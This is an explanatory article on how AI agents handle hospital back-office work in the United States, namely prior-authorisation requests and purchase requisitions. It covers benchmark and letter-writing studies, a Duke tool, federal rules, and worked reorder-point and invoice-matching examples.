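# AI agents in hospital administration: prior-authorisation letters, purchase requisitions and the approvals they need

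## Hospital back-office work and what an AI agent adds

An AI agent is a language model, connected to software tools, that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Some hospitals in the United States have begun to use agents for office work, meaning the forms, requests, orders and payments that surround treatment. Two examples are prior authorisation, in which the hospital asks a patient's insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it, and purchase requisitions, which wards or departments file to ask their own hospital to buy supplies. Agents that diagnose or treat patients are a separate matter, with risks of their own.

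### The systems and the gaps between them

A hospital's back office deals mostly with money and materials. One group of staff checks what a patient's insurance covers, obtains approvals, sends bills (claims) to the insurer and contests any it refuses. Hospitals call this work the revenue cycle. Another group buys gloves, implants and drugs, checks the deliveries and pays the suppliers.

Each group has its own software. The electronic health record (EHR) holds patients' charts, with their diagnoses, clinical notes and test results. The enterprise resource planning system (ERP) is the hospital's system of record for purchasing, stock and finance. The payer (the insurer or public programme that pays for the care) runs a web portal where hospital staff log in to file requests and look up decisions. Staff also still send documents to payers and equipment suppliers by fax, using either a machine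 or software.

Much of the work is moving information between separate computer systems. Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 hours of observing real administrative work to build *HealthAdminBench*, a set of simulated hospital systems for testing agents, and they report that staff routinely moved information between systems. In a typical case from OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), a clinician recommends an MRI scan and the chart already contains the facts the insurer wants, but a member of staff has to find them and type them into a separate portal. Ordinary software often cannot transfer this information because many of the older systems have no API, an interface that lets one program query another directly.

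### What the work costs

Estimates of the cost differ by what they count. Bedi and colleagues cite more than $1 trillion a year for all healthcare administration in the United States, which covers far more than hospitals' dealings with payers. The American Hospital Association's *Costs of Caring 2026* (2026) gives a narrower figure of about $43 billion, which hospitals spent in 2025 trying to collect payment for care they had already delivered. The association also puts the cost of overturning denied claims at nearly $18 billion. Neither sum isolates prior authorisation, which comes before the care, but the association lists it among the reasons hospitals have to staff large billing and appeals teams. The average hospital employed about 64 administrative and billing staff for these functions in 2024, roughly 6.5% of its workforce.

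The $43 billion should be treated with some caution because it is the association's estimate from its own survey, and the association is a lobbying group, as Fierce Healthcare's *AHA: Hospitals' total expenses rose by 7.5% in 2025* notes. Its account of wasted effort does have outside support from an analysis it cites in the journal *Health Affairs*. The analysis covers Medicare Advantage, the private plans that deliver the public insurance programme for older Americans. Those plans denied about 17% of claims at first submission, and 57% of the denials were later overturned, so the insurers ended up paying most of the claims they had denied, after extra work on both sides. Medicare Advantage insurers also decided nearly 53 million prior-authorisation requests in 2024, about 1.7 for every person enrolled.

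There is less data on purchasing. Fierce Healthcare reports that supplies make up 19% of hospital expenses and that spending on them rose 9.9% in 2025, but these figures cover the goods, not the clerical work of ordering them.

CAQH, an industry body, counts the administrative transactions between payers and providers (hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices). Its 2025 Index estimates that these transactions cost about $75 billion a year in medicine and that further automation could save $18.7 billion of that (CAQH, 2025). A manual transaction costs a medical provider about $7 to $8, against about $3 for an electronic one. Health plans reported that 98% of claims were fully electronic, but only 40% of prior authorisations were, up from 31% two editions earlier. For attachments, the supporting documents sent with a claim, the share fell from 32% to 24% in a year when a ransomware attack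 on the clearing firm Change Healthcare pushed many offices back to manual work.

These figures also give hospitals a reason to try standard electronic messages before an agent. CAQH (2026) estimates that a provider saves 15 minutes on each prior authorisation it sends this way instead of by fax, email or post, and that saving requires no AI. CAQH (2025) gives January 2027 as the date of the federal requirements for electronic prior authorisation. If every payer and hospital had an electronic link, an agent that clicks through portals would have less to do. But 63% of medical plans were still building their side of the link, and only 20% of providers had started on theirs. Even with a link, someone must still find the right note in a long chart and check whether it meets the payer's conditions, and a language model can help more with that work than the link can. CAQH values the possible saving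 on prior authorisation at only $461 million a year, around 2.5% of the total it thinks automation could save.

These amounts are all for the United States. Payers in other countries also require advance approval for some treatments, under other names. France calls this *accord préalable*, and Australia's public medicines scheme lists certain drugs as "authority required".

### How an agent works

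An agent works in a loop. It reads the screen or the data, chooses a step, takes it, and reads the result. Bedi and colleagues describe this loop formally. At step $t$ the software is in a state $s_t$, which includes every open page, half-filled field and status flag. The agent receives only an observation, $o_t = O(s_t)$, which is either a screenshot or a structured list of the buttons and fields on the page. It selects an action $a_t$, such as a click, a typed entry, a menu choice or a file upload, based on its instructions and the history so far. The browser executes the action, the software moves to a new state $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, and the agent observes again. The loop ends when the task is complete or the agent reaches a fixed limit on steps.

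The difference between $s_t$ and $o_t$ matters a good deal in a hospital. Suppose a note two tabs away contradicts the request the agent is filling in. The note is part of the state, but it has no influence on the agent's next step unless the agent opens it.

OpenAI describes the same loop in *computer using agent*. The model reasons over its current and past screenshots, then clicks, scrolls or types, and repeats this until it decides that the task is finished or that it needs the user. It asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as entering login details. So in ordinary use the model judges when the task is done. Bedi and colleagues could check that judgement in the simulated hospital against the final state of every form, but a hospital that deploys an agent needs another way to check it.

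Hospitals had automation long before AI agents, mostly in the form of scripts that repeat a fixed sequence of steps. TechTarget's *Agentic AI evolution begins to pave way for autonomous revenue cycle* contrasts traditional automation, which follows fixed rules for repetitive tasks, with agents, which can make more complex decisions along the way. A script that copies a membership number into the third box on a page will fail, or fill the wrong box, once the payer rearranges the page. An agent reads the page afresh each time, so it may well still fill in the right box. However, an agent is less predictable than a script, because a language model might act differently on the same page from one day to the next.

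An agent's flexibility is more useful when conditions change often, and in hospital back-office work they change constantly. Prashant Karamchandani of the consultancy Chartis told TechTarget that payers keep changing their rules and that the information from clinicians shifts too. This is a good reason to prefer an agent to a script, but Karamchandani takes it as a reason to doubt full automation of any kind, since someone will always have to revisit the set-up.

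An agent also differs from a tool that only writes or summarises, which leaves a person to read the text and carry out the next step. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a workspace with templates for discharge summaries, clinical letters and supporting text for prior authorisations. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* describes a tool that reads patient charts at Sentara Health, a system of 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina. Case managers ask it questions, and it answers with a summary and citations that open the original entries. The staff then do the planning. A product's name doesn't reliably show which kind of tool a hospital has. ChatGPT for Healthcare began with the drafting templates, but by November 2026 the same workspace also offered agents that click and type.

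### Drafts and commit actions

Whether a step takes effect outside the draft matters more than the product. Filling in a form, choosing an attachment and composing a letter change only the draft, and a person who dislikes the result can delete it. Submitting the form, sending the fax and issuing the order are commit actions, meaning they take effect outside the draft. A fax sent to the wrong number leaves a patient's records on a stranger's machine, and once a purchase order reaches a supplier, the hospital may owe the money.

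The tasks that Bedi and colleagues set their agents range from looking up information to submitting requests. An easy task asks the agent to find out whether a referral needs prior authorisation and note the answer. A hard one asks it to submit the request through the payer's portal and record the authorisation in the EHR. In some hard tasks, the agent should stop without submitting because a document is missing or invalid. The researchers count a task as done only if every part is right, because a small omission can void a submission. By that standard, the best agent they tried in April 2026 completed 36.3% of the tasks.

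A drafting tool never sends a letter or submits a requisition itself. A fixed script does, but only by following steps that someone wrote beforehand. An agent can do so through steps that nobody has seen, which raises questions about who approves what that the older tools did not. OpenAI tells healthcare customers that they can configure approvals and agent access and keep audit logs, so the hospital chooses the settings.

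### What hospitals say they use agents for

The most detailed account of systems in daily use comes from Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals from Salt Lake City. Ryan Smith, its chief digital officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that an agent sorts every incoming IT support ticket, more than 150,000 in five months, and has saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. That is about eight minutes a ticket if both numbers cover the same months, which is believable. Intermountain also says that an AI service for human-resources questions has handled about 35,000 enquiries without anyone opening a case, and that this equals the work of about 40 full-time posts. This claim is harder to follow, because 40 people work about 80,000 hours a year, which would mean more than two hours per enquiry, and Smith gives no period for either figure.

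Intermountain has built a tool whose agents compare clinical documentation with each payer's requirements. Smith credits it with a 50% improvement in outcomes after a claim is denied, but gives no baseline and doesn't define the measure. All of these figures come from Intermountain itself.

Other hospital systems are more cautious. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine, which has 11 hospitals around Chicago, reported early success in administrative workflows, documentation support and coding (turning notes into billing codes). He described these as lower-stakes settings with "a reasonable error tolerance". Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham said that governance, security and monitoring have to come first, and that her organisation had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Her remark does not cover office work. HonorHealth in Arizona was using agents for follow-up after discharge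 and for tests before surgery, but only in the departments that first tried them. None of the four organisations described an agent that submits prior-authorisation requests or raises purchase requisitions.

Sorting work by stakes, as Shelley does, seems to be common. Manatt's *AI Agents as the GLP-1s of the Health System?*, a law firm's account of an April 2026 conference of healthcare leaders, reports that health systems let back-office tools move faster, with lighter governance than tools used in patient care. That rule is sensible for an agent that sorts IT tickets, but it fits prior authorisation less well because a botched request can delay a patient's treatment, even though the work is clerical. The firm adds that most organisations have not yet made long-term monitoring of agents part of their operations.

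Mount Sinai Health System in New York is working out which parts of its revenue cycle to hand over to AI. Salonia Brown, who runs the revenue cycle there, warns in *3 ways AI is changing the healthcare revenue cycle* (Gayton, 2026) that a hospital without clear workflows and a named owner for each exception ends up "digitizing dysfunction". Her warning is more interesting than an endorsement would have been, because the interview is part of a series branded by Adonis, a company that builds agents for denied claims.

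On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named CVS Health, Cigna Healthcare, Abridge and Ambience as partners in applying its agents to authorisation requests, referrals and other work. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, describes this as testing. None of the four is a hospital. Cigna is an insurer, CVS Health owns an insurer and pharmacies, and Abridge and Ambience sell software to clinicians. Google's healthcare agent is in preview, and Engadget's *Google turns Gemini towards medical paperwork* lists HCA Healthcare, Northwell Health and Hartford HealthCare among the launch customers. Being listed shows only that a hospital has signed up, though results may follow later.

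Forecasts vary. The chief executive of Innovaccer, which sells this kind of software, told TechTarget that AI could be running high-volume administrative work under human oversight in two or three years. Karamchandani expects some autonomous functions within three to five years and thinks true autonomy may take more than a decade.

Innovaccer and CHIME, an association of hospital IT executives, surveyed leaders at 73 provider organisations, and 72% said they still handled prior authorisations entirely by hand, according to NewsBreak's *Prior authorizations remain manual at most health systems despite widespread AI use*. The sample is small and one of the two sponsors has a product to sell. The result can still be reconciled with CAQH's 40%, because CAQH counts transactions while the survey counts organisations, and a clerk who types a request into a portal may call that working by hand. The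 leaders said that doubts about AI's accuracy held them back more than its cost.

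## How an agent prepares a prior-authorisation request

A prior-authorisation request can go through ten steps, although many end at the payer's first decision. An agent could do most of the work, but some payers want a phone call before they decide, and only a doctor can conduct it. Until someone submits the request, every step changes only a draft. After submission, the hospital can correct or withdraw the request, but it can't recall the records it has sent.

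| Step | Input | Output | Can the hospital undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the treatment needs approval | Doctor's order, patient's insurance plan | Yes or no, with the source | Yes, until treatment starts |
| Find the payer's policy | Plan, treatment, date | Current list of criteria | Yes |
| Match the chart to the criteria | Notes, prescriptions, test results | Each criterion marked met, unmet or unclear, with evidence | Yes |
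| Write the letter and fill in the form | Matched evidence, codes, doses, dates | Draft request | Yes |
| Choose the attachments | Chart documents, payer's list of requirements | Set of supporting records | Yes, until someone sends it |
| Submit | Finished request | Payer's reference number | Only in part: the payer keeps the records |
| Answer the payer's questions | Payer's message, chart | Further records or an explanation | No, once sent |
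| Doctor-to-doctor call | Summary of the case, a doctor's time | Decision, or a request for more evidence | No |
| Record the decision | Payer's notice | Status, limits and end date in the EHR | The hospital can fix its own entry, but only the payer can change the decision |
| Appeal | Reason for the denial, any new evidence | Appeal letter and a second decision | The draft yes, the filed appeal only in part |

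### One request with a complete record

In this example, a woman has rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Her rheumatologist orders abatacept, a biologic (a drug made with living cells), to be given by infusion at the hospital. Her payer applies step therapy, a rule that cheaper treatments must have failed before it covers a more expensive one. Here, two older drugs must have failed. She took methotrexate, 20 mg a week, for 18 months and then hydroxychloroquine for six months, and neither controlled the disease. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) uses the same two drugs and durations in one of its test cases. The other details here are fictional.

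The agent starts with the order and the patient's insurance details, and finds abatacept on the payer's list of treatments that need approval. The agent only reads information at this step, but wrongly concluding that a treatment needs no approval can be expensive. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which develops software for the Duke Health system in North Carolina, Duke often has to pay for costly drugs up front and is reimbursed only if the payer has authorised them.

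Next the agent needs the right policy, and a payer may have more than one for the same drug. Abatacept also comes as an injection that patients can give themselves at home. Insurers usually cover the injection under a plan's pharmacy benefit and a hospital infusion under its medical benefit, so an agent that opens the pharmacy policy could address the wrong criteria. For the infusion, this payer has four criteria: a rheumatologist's diagnosis, failure of two older drugs after at least three months on each, a negative tuberculosis test within the past year, and no other biologic at the same time.

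Matching the chart to these criteria takes the most reading. For each older drug, the agent needs the name, dose, length of treatment and reason for stopping. The medication list has the name, dose and dates, but the reason is often only in a clinic note. Here the agent finds a note from the end of the methotrexate treatment in which the rheumatologist counted nine swollen joints, and a similar note about hydroxychloroquine. It writes one line for each criterion, with a link to the supporting entry, so that a member of staff can check the claim without searching the whole chart. All four criteria are met. If either note were missing, it would be much harder for the agent to decide whether to continue.

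The agent uses the same evidence to explain in the letter why this patient needs this drug and to fill in the exact codes, quantities and dates on the form. The billing code for abatacept counts the drug in units of 10 mg, so a 750 mg infusion is 75 units. The patient has infusions at the start, after two weeks, after four weeks and then every four weeks. That is 14 infusions in the first year, or 1,050 units. If the agent enters 14 units, the payer could approve the request and later refuse nearly all of the bill. Ordinary software should do this calculation because it will do it the same way every time.

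The agent then attaches the two clinic notes, the medication record and the tuberculosis result. It should leave out the rest of the chart, since the payer doesn't need her psychiatric history to decide whether to cover treatment for her joints.

Submitting the request is the first commit action. The payer's portal returns a reference number, and the agent copies it into the EHR. If someone notices an error later, the hospital can send a correction, but the payer will still have the first version and its attachments.

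If the payer asks when a doctor last examined the patient's joints, the agent can find the date and draft a reply. If it asks why the patient shouldn't try a third older drug, the agent should pass the question to the rheumatologist, because the answer depends on medical judgement. The payer may also want one of its own doctors to discuss the case with the rheumatologist by phone, which US insurers call a peer-to-peer review. An agent can book the call and put the evidence on one page. Most of the letters in Awan and Raza's test offered such a call, though the prompt hadn't asked for one, so doctors should check whether a letter commits them to a call before they sign it.

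In this case the payer approves the infusions for 12 months. The agent records the reference number, the quantity and the end date, and compares them with the hospital's request. If the payer had approved only six months, the EHR would still show the request as approved, but the second half of the year would not be covered.

If the payer had refused, the agent would have compared the reason for the denial with the four criteria and drafted an appeal that addressed it. The appeal goes to the plan first. If it fails, a patient with private insurance can ask for an external review by an independent body. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview from a health-policy research organisation, traces this right to the Affordable Care Act. A weak appeal may use up one of these chances, so appeals deserve as much checking as the original request.

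### What the models put in their letters

Awan and Raza, two independent researchers, tested the letter-writing step by itself. Their March 2026 preprint covers 45 synthetic cases, nine each from rheumatology, psychiatry, oncology, cardiology and orthopaedics. Three language models each wrote one letter per case, for a total of 135. The only earlier work on such letters they cite is a case report in which ChatGPT drafted a single orthopaedic request.

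Each prompt contained the patient's age, sex and insurance plan, the diagnosis with its code, the requested treatment with its dose, and the full history of earlier treatments. It also included an instruction to write a complete letter to the insurer. Awan and Raza left out the insurer's most likely reason for denying the request, such as a rule that two older arthritis drugs must have failed. They wanted to see whether the models already knew such rules and would address them unprompted.

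Awan and Raza scored the letters from 0 to 2 on each of six criteria: clinical accuracy, the argument that the treatment is necessary, the account of earlier treatments, anticipation of the insurer's objection, the standard parts of a letter, and professional quality. All three models averaged more than 97% of the maximum score of 12. Awan and Raza also recorded, without scoring them, other details in each letter that insurers often want.

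| Awan and Raza's results | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 12 | 11.69 | 11.98 | 11.82 |
| Letters with full marks, out of 45 | 32 | 44 | 39 |
| Full marks for anticipating a step-therapy objection, out of 16 | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| Letters with a billing code | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Letters with the requested duration | 0% | 27% | 0% |
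| Letters with the place of treatment | 0% | 27% | 16% |
| Letters with a follow-up plan | 7% | 27% | 9% |
| Average length in words | 372 | 610 | 466 |

Much of the score depends on how accurately a model copies facts from the prompt into the letter. This is useful, and all three models did it very well, but a model that copies faithfully also copies mistakes. Awan and Raza had the cases reviewed before the test, which led to corrections in 14 diagnosis codes. Without those corrections, the models would presumably have copied the wrong codes into the letters.

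The step-therapy result is more informative because the models had to supply something not in the prompt. A letter for the arthritis patient might list methotrexate and hydroxychloroquine with the right doses and dates but omit that together they satisfy the insurer's two-drug rule. GPT-4o lost marks for this kind of omission in half of the step-therapy cases. An agent that has already found the payer's policy would have the rule, so the difference between models should matter less in practice, as Awan and Raza acknowledge.

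In four cases no model got full marks. One was a request for injections into arthritic knees under a Medicare Advantage plan. The letters mentioned the patient's earlier physiotherapy and steroid injections, but none connected them to the plan's requirement that both have failed. The other three concerned two heart drugs and a cell therapy for lymphoma. Awan and Raza think these cases were difficult because the approval criteria are new, vary between insurers or leave the insurer a lot of discretion. They recommend that software send such requests to a clinician for extra review instead of producing a standard letter.

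The missing billing codes and durations are the most practical finding. Awan and Raza suggest that the models learnt from plenty of medical writing but very little payer paperwork, which is plausible, though the prompt also never asked for these details. Asking for them might have made the letters more complete, but it would not be enough for billing codes, because the prompts didn't supply them either. Awan and Raza checked whether a letter contained a code but did not report whether the code was right, so even the letters that look complete may contain a wrong one. They propose that ordinary software take the codes, dates and place of treatment from the hospital's own systems and leave the model to write the clinical argument.

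The preprint also reports no invented clinical facts in any of the 135 letters. This is encouraging, but the models were given every fact they needed, which made invention less likely. Awan and Raza expect more errors when records are incomplete. They also compared only five letters with their cases in detail by hand. If one letter in five had contained an invented fact, a check of five letters would still have found none about a third of the time.

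The scores have a similar problem. A program did the first round of scoring by searching for matching text, and a manual check then made 62 corrections, all upwards. That check looked for marks the program had wrongly withheld, but nobody looked systematically for marks it had wrongly given. Each model also wrote only one letter per case, so the results don't show how much a model's letters for the same case vary.

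Awan and Raza did not send any letters to insurers, so they could not measure approvals. They estimate that a doctor could review a draft in 5 to 10 minutes instead of spending 20 to 30 minutes writing a letter, but they didn't time anyone. Newer models have superseded all three, and the exact scores are probably out of date. The advice to take billing codes from a reliable record still applies, since a newer model can't determine which code a hospital will bill unless it has access to that information.

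### A tool in use at Duke

Duke's Medical Prior Authorization Assistant is a better guide to the matching step because it starts from real charts. A staff member enters the patient's record number, and the tool retrieves notes, test results, orders, medications and diagnosis codes from the EHR. A language model then compares them with the payer's criteria for a particular drug. Duke began with four drugs, chosen for their high monthly volumes, many denials and high costs: Ocrevus for multiple sclerosis, Botox for migraine, and Pluvicto and Darzalex Faspro for cancer.

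If the patient meets all the criteria, the tool drafts a cover letter and a checklist of documents, which the member of staff uses to select the records. If not, it displays an instruction to stop and lists the criteria the patient does and does not meet. It can also draft appeals. It is closer to a drafting tool than to an agent, because people start each search and choose what to send.

To test the tool, the institute took past requests, including approvals and denials, and prepared a correct answer for each. The tool reached the right overall conclusion in all 83 cases for the three drugs whose evaluations were complete. It made 7 errors across 970 criteria (0.7%), all in the supporting documentation. If each error fell in a different case, about one request in twelve contained an error.

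These results probably overstate how well the tool works. Whenever it gave a wrong answer, the team revised the prompt, added source data if necessary, and ran the case again. The team therefore tested the tool on some of the same cases that it had used to improve the tool. New patients are a harder test because their notes may use wording that the team has never seen.

The Ocrevus version went live on 12 January 2026 and the Botox version on 23 February. Duke is measuring how long requests take, how often payers deny them and how much staff time they need, but its April 2026 account gives no results for any of these. Duke's evidence supports using a language model to find and organise facts for a few well-defined drugs, but it doesn't yet show that patients get treatment sooner.

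### Federal deadlines and electronic requests

Even with a good request, the hospital has to wait for the payer's answer. A rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public insurance programmes, limits that wait. Since January 2026, the rule, CMS-0057-F, has required the payers it covers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days (CMS, 2024). An extension can take the standard limit to 14 days in total, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*.

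The rule applies to Medicare Advantage plans, to Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (public cover for people on low incomes and for children), and to plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Marketplace plans don't have to meet the time limits. The rule doesn't apply to employers' own plans.

A payer under the rule must also give a specific reason when it denies a request, whether the request came by portal, fax, email, post or phone. It could cite the criterion the patient did not meet or explain why the documents were insufficient. An agent drafting an appeal can then look for evidence on the disputed point instead of resending the whole file. Payers must also publish figures on their prior-authorisation decisions every year, and the first set was due by 31 March 2026.

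CMS-0057-F does not cover drugs, which is a large exception. The arthritis patient's request therefore gets neither the seven-day limit nor the right to a specific reason under the rule, although other laws may give her something similar. The rule also does not cover the four medicines in Duke's first phase.

From 1 January 2027, the same payers must provide an electronic interface for requests. A hospital's software will be able to check whether a service needs approval and which documents the payer requires, send the request, and receive the answer. The answer must be an approval with its end date or conditions, a denial with a specific reason, or a request for more information. An agent that receives this as structured data doesn't have to interpret a scanned letter to find out whether the payer approved the request. Hospitals in the Medicare programme that rewards good use of electronic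 records must confirm only that they made at least one request through such an interface in the 2027 reporting period, or claim an exclusion.

The interfaces use FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data between programs. CMS recommends detailed specifications for particular parts of the job, and they correspond quite closely to the steps of a request:

- Coverage Requirements Discovery deals with whether a treatment needs approval.
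- Documentation Templates and Rules deals with the payer's questions and the evidence for the answers.
- Prior Authorization Support carries the request and the decision.

A fourth specification, Clinical Data Exchange, covers attachments. An older format for electronic requests, X12 278, remains a legal standard, but only a minority of health plans use it, according to CMS (2026). CMS's page about the rule says the government announced in February 2024 that it would not take action against organisations that use FHIR instead.

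In April 2026 the agency proposed to extend much of this to drugs (CMS, 2026). From 1 October 2027, payers would have to handle requests for drugs covered under the medical benefit, such as hospital infusions, through the same interface. Drugs under the pharmacy benefit would use separate pharmacy standards. Marketplace plans would have 72 hours to decide on a standard drug request and 24 hours on an urgent one, and Medicaid plans would also have new limits. Both types of plan would have to give specific reasons for denying drugs.

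In August 2026 the government finalised one part of the proposal, adopting newer versions of the data specifications through its annual hospital payment rule, effective 1 October, according to *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule*, a notice from WEDI, an industry group for electronic health data. The notice still describes the drug requirements as a proposal. In October a separate federal rule removed 14 of the technical criteria for certified health-record software but kept those for electronic prior authorisation, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

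The January 2027 deadline still stood in mid-November, but few payers were ready for it, according to TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026). Hospitals and their agents will probably need portals and fax machines for some time after the deadline.

### AI on the payer's side

The payer may also use AI to process the hospital agent's request. KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states in which 84% used AI or machine learning for some purpose. Prior authorisation was one of several uses, so fewer may use it for that. KFF warns that such systems can make wrong decisions when their data are incorrect or incomplete. A missing billing code that an experienced clerk would have queried might therefore do more harm when software processes the request first.

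Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, is testing this approach in six states. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction model, or WISeR, pays technology companies to help decide prior-authorisation requests for selected services. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study of the first six months, which compared those states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Use of epidural steroid injections, given for back pain, fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorisation itself, since WISeR introduced both together.

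Several laws limit what payers may do with these tools. Medicare Advantage plans may not use software that doesn't account for a patient's individual circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. Some states have gone further. Iowa allows AI to do the first review but not to be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make any denial based on medical necessity.

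Nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to a KFF count reported by Digital Health Insights. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven from this year alone, but the two counts overlap, since both include Alabama's law. Neither count is a good guide to how many patients benefit, because states generally can't regulate self-insured plans, in which an employer pays for its workers' care directly. KFF notes that most workers with employer insurance are in such plans. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen require a person to sign off on an AI decision without specifying what that involves.

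These human-review laws bind insurers and the companies that review requests for them. They don't require a hospital to have a person check a request its own agent wrote, so the hospital has to decide for itself whether to require that check or look to other rules.

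## How an agent raises a purchase requisition

Most hospital purchases need someone's approval, whether a clerk or an agent wrote the requisition. Once a manager approves it, the requisition becomes a purchase order, which commits the hospital to pay a supplier. An agent can do much of the clerical work before and after that approval. Mistakes are harder to undo once the order is placed, because staff can delete a bad requisition but need the supplier's agreement to cancel an order.

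### When to reorder

Suppose a hospital storeroom hands out about 40 boxes of examination gloves a day and the supplier takes five days to deliver. If the storeroom waits until the shelf is nearly empty, the wards will run out before the delivery arrives. The textbook solution is a reorder point, $R$, which is the stock level at which to place the next order:

$$R = dL + z\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

Here $d$ is the average daily demand, $L$ is the lead time in days, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of daily demand, and $z$ depends on how much risk of running out the hospital will accept. The first term is the expected use during the wait, which is 40 × 5 = 200 boxes. The second is a safety stock in case the wards use more than usual. Busy and quiet days partly cancel out, so the safety stock grows with the square root of the lead time. If $\sigma$ is 8 and $z$ is 1.65, the safety stock is 1.65 ×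 8 × √5, or about 30 boxes, and the storeroom should reorder when stock falls to about 230 boxes.

If daily demand roughly follows a normal distribution and one day's use doesn't affect the next, a $z$ of 1.65 gives about a 95% chance that the stock lasts until the delivery. Raising that to 99% takes a $z$ of 2.33 and only about 12 more boxes.

Ordinary software can do this calculation every night for thousands of products. It should count the boxes already on order as well as those on the shelf, or it will order more gloves every night until the first delivery arrives. It also needs a correct stock count, which hospitals don't always have.

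There is some evidence against giving the calculation to a language model. *AIM-Bench* (2025) tested five models on restocking decisions and found biases in most of the models. It tested for biases common among human buyers, such as ordering too close to average demand or reacting too strongly to the latest sales.

A language model is more useful for the information that goes into the formula. If the supplier emails to say that gloves now take ten days to arrive, the reorder point rises to about 442 boxes, and a storeroom with 300 should order immediately. An agent can find the new lead time in the email and propose the change, although someone should check that the message is genuine. Lead times also vary without warning. The usual extension of the formula adds their standard deviation, $\sigma_L$:

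$$R = dL + z\sqrt{L\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma_L^2}$$

If $\sigma_L$ is one day, the reorder point for the gloves is about 272 boxes.

Some requests start with a message from staff instead of a stock count. A nurse might write, "We're nearly out of the small purple gloves." That message has no product code or quantity, so ordinary software can't do much with it. A language model can suggest the likely product and prompt the nurse for the number of boxes the ward needs. It can also compare product descriptions to find a possible substitute, which the reorder formula can't do.

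### From requisition to payment

When the stock of gloves falls to 228 boxes, the agent looks for the product in the item master, the hospital's reference list of products with their codes, units, suppliers and contract prices. The list may contain similar gloves in different materials and old entries that nobody has removed. Choosing the wrong entry affects every later step, because the supplier, price and unit come from it.

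In this example, the storeroom needs a ten-day supply of 400 boxes, and the supplier sells cases of ten boxes. The agent should request 40 cases. If it enters 400, the hospital will receive 4,000 boxes, enough for 100 days. Ordinary software should do this conversion, as it should for the infusion units in a prior-authorisation request.

The agent then finds the contract price of $60 a case, calculates a total of $2,400 and checks that the department has enough money left in its budget. It drafts the requisition with the product, quantity, price, delivery address and reason for the purchase. Once submitted, the requisition goes to an approver, who usually depends on the amount. The approver can still reject it, and the hospital would lose only a few minutes of work.

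After approval, the ERP system turns the requisition into a purchase order and sends it to the supplier. This is the first step that binds the hospital to an outside company. The supplier might cancel the order without charge on the same day, but once the goods have shipped, the hospital may have to pay to return them. Suppliers may refuse to take back sterile or refrigerated products.

When the gloves arrive, a member of staff should count or scan the cases, because an agent can read the delivery note but can't confirm from it what is on the pallet. The hospital can then compare the order, the receipt and the supplier's invoice, a check accountants call a three-way match.

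| | Purchase order | Goods receipt | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of gloves | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Price per case | $60 | | $62 |
| Total | $2,400 | | $2,480 |

In this example, two cases are missing and the price per case is $2 too high. The hospital owes $2,280 for the goods it has received, which is $200 less than the invoice. Ordinary software can find both differences. The agent can look for an email explaining the missing cases and draft a query about the price. If the hospital pays the full invoice by mistake, it will have to ask the supplier for the $200 back.

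Matching the order, receipt and invoice protects the hospital only if the three records are independent. An agent that orders 40 cases and also enters the receipt might copy the number from its own order. If only 38 cases arrived, an invoice for 40 would still match, and the hospital would pay for two it never received. Hospitals have long guarded against the same problem among staff with segregation of duties, the rule that no one person or account may request, approve, receive and pay for the same purchase.

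### What is different about hospital purchasing

Many US hospitals buy through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate contracts for large numbers of hospitals, but a contract doesn't guarantee that a hospital pays the agreed price. Bill Selles of Vizient, one of these organisations, told Healthcare Purchasing News' *Building the Intelligent Supply Chain* that the industry loses tens of billions of dollars between signing contracts and carrying them out. The causes include wrong prices and purchases outside the contract. Vizient sells services to recover this money, so its estimate isn't independent. Even so, checking the contract before each purchase is a suitable job for an agent.

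To choose a supplier, an agent needs the terms of the hospital's contracts as well as the price list. Some contracts offer a discount or rebate to a hospital that buys most of a product from one supplier. If the hospital buys gloves elsewhere because they are cheaper that day, it could lose the discount on all its other gloves.

Healthcare Business Today's *How GPOs are Reshaping Hospital Supply Chains Using AI* describes group purchasing organisations using AI to clean up item masters, compare prices and suggest substitutes. Small and rural hospitals depend more on these organisations because they have fewer specialists, so they may get an AI purchasing agent through their group instead of setting one up themselves.

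Clinicians' preferences also limit what an agent can change. Two artificial hips might have similar descriptions in the item master but need different surgical instruments, and a surgeon may have trained with only one of the hips, so an agent shouldn't substitute one for the other to save money. Hospitals sometimes requisition an implant after using it. A supplier's representative may bring several sizes to the operating theatre, and the hospital raises a "bill-only" requisition for the one the surgeon used. By then the implant is in the patient, so an approver can question the price but can't prevent the purchase.

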